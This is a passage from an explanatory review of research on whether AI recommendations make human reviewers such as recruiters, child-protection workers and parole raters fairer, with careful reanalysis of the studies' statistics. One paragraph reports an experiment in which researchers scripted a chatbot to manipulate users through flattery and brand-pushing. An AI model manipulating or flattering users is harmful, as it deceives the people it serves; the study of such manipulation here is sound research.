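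Each share is out of all the women or all the men with CVs online that month, whatever their occupation, so the ratio depends heavily on which jobs employers advertise. Suppose the database contains 1,000 women, of whom 800 are nurses and 200 electricians, and 1,000 men, of whom 200 are nurses and 800 electricians. A recruiter who ignores gender and contacts 20 people per job will contact, on average, 16 women and 4 men for a nursing job, and 4 women and 16 men for an electrician's job. Her parity is 0.79 if 40% of the jobs are in nursing, and 0.89 if 45% are.

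### Fairer than the recruiters or the AI alone

Recruiters who skipped the list had a parity of 0.813. To see what the AI would have done alone, Kaya and Bogers took as many candidates from the top of each list as the recruiter had contacted for that job. These top candidates had a parity of 0.699. Recruiters who used the list had a parity of 0.854. The candidates they took from the list had a parity of 0.791, and the ones they found by searching afterwards had 0.876.

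An even blend of the recruiters and the AI should fall between 0.699 and 0.813. The self-reflection hypothesis predicts a result closer to parity than the blend, which is what Kaya and Bogers found. A recruiter who sees a list dominated by men might wonder whether her own searches have the same problem and take more care to find women.

The benefit is small, however. Given the share of women in the database, a rise from 0.813 to 0.854 means about one more woman among every 100 people contacted. Kaya and Bogers report this difference as 0.063, but it is 0.041. They probably copied 0.063 by mistake from the difference between 0.876 and 0.813, which they also report. They found the difference between recruiters with and without the list statistically significant (*p* < 0.05), which is plausible for 0.041 too, because they compared the two groups month by month.

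More surprisingly, recruiters who had looked at the AI's list also found more women in their own searches, when they were no longer choosing from the list, than recruiters who had never looked at it. About a quarter of the men these recruiters contacted came from the list (calculated from the three parities), so most of their choices did not come directly from the AI.

### Does closer scrutiny make selection fairer?

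Kaya and Bogers think that recruiters choose more fairly when they examine candidates more closely. They base this on the stages of a search. Recruiters see many summaries, click on some and contact fewer still, and the parity rises at each stage:

| | List skipped | List used, all candidates | Taken from the list | Found by searching afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
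| Clicked | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |
| Contacted ÷ viewed (calculated) | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

The last row compares how often recruiters contacted the women and men whose summaries they had seen. A value of 1.18 means they contacted the women 18% more often.

Recruiters may have favoured women because they were trying, consciously or not, to put together a more diverse group, as Kaya and Bogers suggest. But recruiters who ignored gender could produce the same result. If the AI or the search engine ranks women too low, a woman needs a stronger CV than a man to appear on the screen. The women a recruiter sees will then be better candidates on average than the men, and a recruiter choosing on merit will contact a larger share of them.

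The hidden names also make it harder to explain the rise in parity by recruiters reflecting on gender. Among candidates on the AI's list, parity rose from 0.650 to 0.743 between viewing and clicking, when recruiters saw only the anonymous summaries. Job titles or types of education in a summary can still indicate gender, but it seems more likely that recruiters mostly clicked on people whose experience suited the job.

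Recruiters who used the list favoured the women they saw by 16%, compared with 18% for recruiters who skipped it. If using the list had made recruiters examine their judgement, the first figure should have been higher than the second. The whole difference in parity between the two groups was already present among the candidates they viewed (0.734 against 0.687). Recruiters could have reflected earlier and written different search queries, but Kaya and Bogers did not identify how looking at the list changed the searches.

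A simpler possibility is that the list left fewer suitable men for recruiters to find in their own searches. Suppose a database has equal numbers of women and men, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men suit a particular job. A recruiter who picks 20 of these people at random will contact 8 women and 12 men on average, a parity of 0.67. Now suppose the AI lists 10 of the suitable women and 30 of the suitable men. The recruiter contacts one woman and three men from the list, then picks 16 people at random from the suitable people who weren't on it. Those are 30 women and 30 men, so on average she picks 8 of each. Her parity is 0.33 for the list, 1 for the search and 0.82 overall. She is fairer than she would have been without the list, even though she never considered gender.

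These invented numbers put the groups in the same order as the Jobindex data, with candidates from the list lowest, recruiters alone higher, and searches after the list highest. Whether this happened depends on how often recruiters passed over people they had already seen, which the published averages don't show.

Some outside evidence supports the idea that working conditions affect bias. Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler studied recruiters on an online platform in Switzerland and found that discrimination against immigrants varied with the time of day. Kaya and Bogers likewise suspect that parity at Jobindex varied from month to month because recruiters had less time per job in busy periods. Neither point concerns model opacity.

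### Recruiters chose when to use the list

The comparison between 0.813 and 0.854 assumes that, without the list, recruiters would have done about the same on the other jobs as they did on the jobs where they skipped it. Recruiters chose when to use the list, whereas random assignment by Jobindex would have made this assumption reasonable. In its summary of an earlier paper on the same tool, NERDS reports that habits and a lack of trust in AI at first limited recruiters' use of the tool.

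The AI's own lists show that the two sets of jobs differed. It produced a list for every job, including those where nobody looked at it. The full lists of 100 candidates had an average parity of 0.642 over all jobs and 0.659 over the jobs where recruiters used them. Since recruiters used the list for 63% of jobs, the parity for skipped jobs follows from

0.63 × 0.659 + 0.37 × (parity for skipped jobs) ≈ 0.642

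which gives about 0.61. This is only approximate, because monthly ratios don't average exactly in this way and the share of skipped jobs may have changed over time.

The same AI was therefore fairer by about 0.05 on the jobs where recruiters used its list. The jobs, or the people available for them, must have differed. Recruiters could not have caused the gap by choosing candidates more carefully, since the AI made its lists without their input. The gap is about as large as the apparent benefit of 0.041.

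If the recruiters' own parity would also have been about 0.05 higher on those jobs, they would have scored about 0.86 without any list. Their actual 0.854 would lie between that and the AI's 0.710 for its top candidates on the same jobs, and an even blend could produce it. Repeating the calculation with the AI's top candidates instead of its full lists gives a smaller difference between the two sets of jobs, about 0.03. That would leave a benefit of roughly 0.01, which is less than the uncertainty in the published averages.

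The jobs probably differed in occupation, among other things. Kaya and Bogers calculated parity separately for 87 job categories, this time counting only the CVs in each category. Parity was 0.59 for electricians, 0.87 for nurses and midwives, 1.39 for senior executives and 2.43 for medical secretaries. If recruiters skipped the list more often for electricians than for medical secretaries, recruiters would look less fair without the list. Kaya and Bogers did not compare recruiters with and without the list within each category, and doing so would be the most useful next step with these data.

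Time pressure may also have contributed. A recruiter with little time might both skip the list and choose candidates less carefully. Her selections would then be less fair because she was rushed, and giving her the list would not have made them fairer.

Differences between recruiters are harder to judge. Kaya and Bogers found that only 2.7% of the variation in parity was between recruiters, and the rest was between jobs handled by the same recruiter. But a ratio based on about 20 contacts varies by about 0.37 through chance alone, so 2.7% of the variance corresponds to a typical difference between recruiters of at least 0.06 (√0.027 × 0.37). Fairer recruiters could therefore still have used the list more.

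Parity also rose over the 27 months on the jobs where recruiters used the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the parity of the AI's own lists for those jobs also rose without anyone retraining the AI, so some of the trend must have come from changes in the jobs or the database.

Even a real benefit would be little evidence about the effect of opacity, because every recruiter who used recommendations had the same neural network, and no group used a readable model or saw explanations. If going through a list of candidates prompts recruiters to search more widely, a list from a simple keyword formula might have the same effect.

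### Candidates' replies and the accuracy trade-off

The hiring experiment left open whether reducing bias has to reduce accuracy. Jobindex recruiters rarely learn who gets a job, so Kaya and Bogers measured accuracy by the share of contacted candidates who responded positively. Across about 57,000 jobs, this share had a correlation of 0.067 with gender parity. Since jobs with higher parity did not get fewer positive replies, Kaya and Bogers conclude that any trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weak.

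A correlation of 0.067 means that parity accounts for 0.45% of the variation in replies (0.067² ≈ 0.0045). The correlation is statistically significant only because there are so many jobs. The result is evidence against a strong tendency for fairer selections to attract less interest. But it is weak evidence about accuracy, mainly because a positive reply shows that a candidate is interested, not that they are qualified. A recruiter could raise her response rate by contacting people who badly want to leave their jobs.

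If women reply positively a little more often than men, contacting more women will raise both parity and the response rate, however well the candidates fit the job. The correlation is also across different jobs, so it could arise if occupations with many women in the database have many people looking for work.

Treating higher parity as fairer is also a problem. A job with a parity of 2 is as unequal as one with a parity of 0.5, but it would be counted as fairer in the correlation than a job with a parity of 1. To test for a trade-off, Kaya and Bogers would need to know whether selections with a parity closer to 1 contained better or worse candidates for the same kind of job.

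### A randomised test in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025) used a better measure of accuracy in *Better Together?* and avoided the problem of self-selected cases. They studied child protection workers in a Colorado county, who meet in teams to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer randomly chose the families for which the team could see an algorithm's risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children.

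The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's history with the agency. It was calculated with a weighted formula. Workers knew what kind of information the formula used, but they saw no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low.

When teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The gaps in this index by race, ethnicity, gender and income shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four gaps, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after tracing it to a software error.

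The trial gives fairly good evidence that an unexplained score improved decisions, and no sign that it harmed disadvantaged children. The evidence that it made outcomes more equal is much weaker. The most striking result is that teams without the algorithm were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other low-risk children, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

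Blending can't easily explain the improvement in children's health. Teams investigated about 30% of cases whether or not they saw the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have got better at telling which children were in danger for reasons the score didn't capture. Among children they chose not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen the score.

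The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. With the score available, teams mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often (*p* = 0.059) and used words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", 4.3 points more often (*p* = 0.039). Discussions did not get significantly longer. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

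This resembles the third step of the self-reflection hypothesis, in which people look at the case more closely. But the workers apparently did so because the score summarised something useful, and no group in the trial received an explained score, so the trial can't show whether the missing explanation mattered. The notes record what teams said about families, so they don't show whether anyone questioned their own judgement of Black children. Grimon and Mills propose a more modest mechanism for that result, in which a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of with a stereotype.

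## Asking reviewers directly to consider bias

If reflection reduces bias, an employer could ask reviewers to reflect instead of hoping that an opaque model will prompt them to. Peng and colleagues proposed requiring people to reflect on and justify their decisions. In the résumé experiment, taking an association test beforehand made people's unaided choices less stereotypical. Other researchers have tried showing people their own decisions labeled as an algorithm's, charting a model's bias, making people stop and think, warning them, and paying them to look for bias.

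### One's own ratings under an algorithm's name

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, found that people notice a bias in their own decisions more readily when they think an algorithm made those decisions. They ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first, in which participants rated how likely they were to rent each of several invented Airbnb listings. Each listing gave a star rating and a host's name that suggested the host was Black or White. Participants then read that a host's race can bias ratings like theirs. Finally, they saw a set of these ratings and judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had affected the ratings.

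The ratings they saw were one of the following:

- their own ratings
- their own ratings, labelled as an algorithm's
- their own ratings, labelled as another person's
- the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their choices

People saw more bias in ratings they believed came from an algorithm or another person, even when the ratings were their own. The same was true for gender, age and attractiveness bias when participants rated drivers from photographs.

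Participants might have recognised their own bias but preferred not to admit it. To discourage this, the researchers offered some of them a cash bonus if their answer matched that of another person who had seen the same decisions, but the difference remained. Participants also thought that star ratings had influenced them as much as they had influenced the algorithm, so they didn't simply believe that algorithms are more easily influenced in general.

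Morewedge (2024), in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, explains the result by the different evidence people use to judge themselves and others. People check themselves for bias by trying to remember whether they thought about race or gender. A manager who has hired only White men may remember thinking only about merit and conclude that he was fair. When he judges someone else's hiring, he has no such memories, so he looks at who got the jobs. Psychologists call this tendency to see bias more easily in others the *bias blind spot*. The participants most prone to it showed the largest difference between how much bias they saw in their own decisions and in the algorithm's.

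In the last experiment, participants could correct ratings. They all saw their own earlier ratings, but some believed these came from an algorithm trained on their decisions. Those people made more corrections, and their final ratings were less biased. With samples this large, even a small effect can be reliable. Some people may also have "corrected" ratings that were already fair, though on average the corrections reduced bias.

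This is probably the best evidence that people can reduce their own bias by examining their own decisions. It also exposes a weakness in the self-reflection hypothesis, because people who saw the ratings under their own name corrected less, even though they had read the same information about bias and seen the same pattern. A recruiter who responds to an opaque model by thinking harder about her own reasons may remember only the good ones.

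### Why the label isn't the same as opacity

Morewedge compares an algorithm to a black box because its decision-making is hidden from us, as other people's thoughts are. This comparison is not evidence for using opaque models, because the experiments by Celiktutan and colleagues compared an algorithm with oneself and did not test whether people see more bias in an opaque algorithm than in a readable one. A recruiter can also judge a readable model, such as a word list, as an outsider. Even if she can follow every step of its arithmetic, she has no memory of good intentions behind its decisions, as she would for her own.

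Their participants also had help that people in the hiring experiment lacked. They saw many of their decisions together, knew which bias to look for, and saw ratings that reproduced their own habits. In the hiring experiment, people looked at one slate of eight candidates. The models had learned from thousands of biographies, not from the participants' choices, so any bias participants noticed in a model's list would have been the model's.

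An employer could provide much of this help without deceiving anyone, for example by training an algorithm on a recruiter's past decisions and showing her what it recommends. Adding up her decisions might also work. In Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), Morewedge says such summaries help people recognise bias, although wanting to protect their self-image still makes this harder.

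A summary is useful only if it covers enough decisions. Anna, the hypothetical recruiter who selects 90% of male surgeons and 75% of female ones, would have to complete about 25 slates before her gender gap was twice its standard error. Until then, she could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. Her employer would also need to know which candidates were qualified, because otherwise she could say that the men were better.

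People are also bad at noticing how much a biased AI has affected them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants said an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. Asking reviewers whether a model swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out.

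### A chart of the model's bias

In their parole experiment, Daish and colleagues tried to show people bias in the model rather than in their own decisions. The 48 participants included equal numbers of Black and White men and women. In one of the three conditions, participants saw a chart of how much the model's accuracy in recommending "deny" differed between ethnic groups, and how much each fact about a candidate contributed to the difference.

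The researchers simulated recommendations that were right exactly half the time for every group and generated the charts at random, so neither could help anyone predict who would reoffend. If the chart made people fairer, it must have done so by drawing their attention to bias.

Daish and colleagues measured ten differences in how each participant treated women and men or Black and White candidates. They report that seven fell significantly, while accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants also found the task harder to use with the chart, giving it an average of 65 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 73 with advice and 76 without AI. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time.

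The reported fall in bias may come only from the increase in the number of decisions, from 8 alone to 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. Four of the eight unaided decisions were about men and four about women, so someone who was right about three men and two women had a gap of 25 points. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time about both men and women has only a 28% chance of finishing those eight decisions with no gap.

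Because the measure ignores the direction of each person's gap, such chance gaps don't cancel out. For unbiased people, their average size is roughly

average gap ≈ 0.8 × √[2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

where *p* is accuracy and *n* is the number of decisions about each group. Four times as many decisions will therefore halve the gap, even if people behave in exactly the same way.

Chance alone would produce average accuracy gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, and the observed gaps were no larger, so this measure gives no evidence that participants were biased in the first place. The variation between participants gives no evidence of bias either. When they worked alone, their gaps had a standard deviation of 22 or 23 points, and chance alone would produce 22.

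The other measures follow the same pattern. With the chart, the ten gaps shrank to between 42% and 60% of their unaided size, averaging 50%. The largest unaided gap was a 40-point difference between ethnic groups in how often participants wrongly denied parole. But each participant's figure came from only two candidates per group, and with so few, chance alone can produce an average gap of about 37 points.

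Differences between women and men also shrank about as much as differences between ethnic groups, although the charts concerned only ethnic bias and nobody told participants that the AI might discriminate by sex. The number of decisions would produce this pattern, which would be surprising if the charts had reduced the differences by making people think about ethnicity.

Daish and colleagues' own simulation found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but they give too little detail to explain why its result differs from this calculation. They had a good reason to ignore the direction of bias, since some people may favour women and others men, and a simple average would hide both. They could keep their measure and remove the problem by comparing only eight matched decisions from each condition.

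Their claim that the chart improved performance has a similar weakness. It refers to the share of parole denials that were correct, which averaged 45% when people decided alone, 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. Half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time overall must also have been right about more than half of their denials. An average of 45% is therefore hard to reconcile with 60% accuracy. Perhaps the researchers gave people a score of zero for any group in which those people denied nobody parole, which would happen most often when people made only eight decisions.

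Participants worked under all three conditions, in varying order, so some made their "unaided" decisions after seeing the charts. Varying the order spreads any lasting effect of the charts across the conditions but doesn't remove it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm. They propose having some people start using it partway through and others stop. In the parole task, comparing people who had just lost the chart with people who had never seen it would show whether the chart had taught the first group to watch for bias.

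### Making people think before they accept advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to stop and reason before continuing. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A hospital might require a doctor to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to decisions made with AI. One version makes people decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice.

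Forcing reduced overreliance in their experiment, but people still followed some wrong predictions in cases where they would have done better without AI. They also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating and complicated. The experiment measured whether people accepted bad advice and did not test whether they treated social groups differently.

There is no general reason to expect that relying less on a model will make people fairer. Suppose a recruiter has a gender gap of −0.10 alone, and forcing lowers the weight she gives a model from 0.6 to 0.3. If the model has a gap of −0.20, blending predicts that the gap in her final decisions will shrink from −0.16 to −0.13. If the model has no gap, hers will grow from −0.04 to −0.07. Deciding first therefore reduces the influence of a fairer model as well as a more biased one. The lenders studied by Zipperling and colleagues all decided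 before they saw the AI's advice, and about half of the original difference between their bias and the AI's remained in their final decisions.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and never shows the first reviewer the advice. A person and an AI decide independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. In every dataset tested, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, it was also more accurate than showing advice with explanations, except where people did no better than chance. The paper gives two reasons why advice does worse: people are not good enough at telling correct from incorrect advice, and they rely on advice too little. People using the neural network in the hiring experiment had both problems.

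This research measured accuracy, not social bias, but the surgeon slates give an idea of how the gender gap might change. If the people and the neural network made unrelated errors, independent decisions would select about 75.3% of the qualified women and 83.6% of the qualified men. People who saw the network's advice selected 67% and 70%. Independent decisions would therefore select more qualified people of both sexes, but the gap would widen from −0.03 to about −0.08. A second reviewer would also have to look at about four in ten surgeons. These figures are probably too optimistic about accuracy, because the same biography will often mislead two people.

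Forcing can also fail when the advice is biased, according to earlier research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites. The paper also reports a new experiment in which 150 people in the United States planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or pushing a particular brand.

Without protection, people followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning during the conversation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers could not detect any benefit compared with no protection. Each group had only 30 people, so requiring a reply may have done less harm than these results suggest. The warning reduced how often people followed the recommendations, but they didn't report greater awareness of manipulation, which suggests that people don't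 have to recognise an influence to resist it.

When the chatbot pushed a brand, the people who had to write a reply never flagged the manipulation and followed the recommendation more often than any other group. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that forcing people to introspect led them to rationalise their choice. The bias blind spot would have the same effect on a recruiter who has to justify her shortlist. She might write down sensible reasons for each choice and feel more certain that gender played no part.

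The chatbot experiment concerned manipulation, not discrimination, and participants didn't have to stay in the hotels they picked. But *Who Does What?* contains similar warnings. It notes that some researchers have found forcing can increase *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

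A warning takes a few seconds to read and doesn't slow down every decision. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-image experiment, some students had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. On the images the AI always misjudged, they made less than half as many errors as students who hadn't read this. The AI's error was systematic, but it was not a social bias.

A student who suspected the model was wrong could look at the image again and see that it contained more light cells than dark ones, but a suspicious recruiter can reread a biography and still not know whether the model has underrated its author for being a woman. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants in a simulated hiring task could adjust an algorithm's scores so that similarly qualified applicants came out equal. The paper points out that people may not notice bias in the scores, especially if they see only a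 summary of each candidate's suitability.

A more specific warning might help, but the evidence is mixed. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, telling people about the model's gender bias roughly undid the harm of explaining its predictions. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals learned that their AI might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it as often as others followed a fair AI.

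Warnings may also lose their effect when repeated. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people who often see the same disclaimer may stop noticing it. Some may even take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more. The students who benefited from the warning classified 60 images with the AI in one session, while a recruiter could see the same warning thousands of times a year.

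### Paying people to look for bias

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* distinguishes between changing people's ability or motivation to resist bias, changing how they think through a decision, and changing how the decision is set up. Cognitive forcing changes how people think. Jobindex changed the set-up by removing names and photographs from its candidate summaries. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, most professionals had a financial motive not to resist bias, because they would have earned more by following the discriminatory AI every time.

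In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan paid people to identify and correct biased predictions. In the first of two experiments with real-world data, this reduced bias compared with a control group without reducing accuracy. The result is unusually relevant because they measured both bias and accuracy. It also shows that people can correct a model's bias without losing the benefit of its better predictions, at least when they have an incentive.

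The second experiment compared paying people to correct bias with paying them to be accurate. The advantage of the bias payment depended on participants' *need for cognition*, a trait reflecting how willing someone is to put effort into thinking, and people high in this trait reduced bias more. *To Trust or to Think* found a similar pattern for cognitive forcing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people high in need for cognition tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply. A prompt to think may therefore help reviewers low in this trait the least, even though they need it most.

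People offered a bonus for finding bias can infer that there is bias to find, so they might start "correcting" a fair model. Testing for that would require offering the same bonus to people whose model is unbiased. Employers would also find the bonus difficult to copy, because they have to know which predictions are biased before they can pay anyone for correcting them, and if they know that, they could often fix the model instead.
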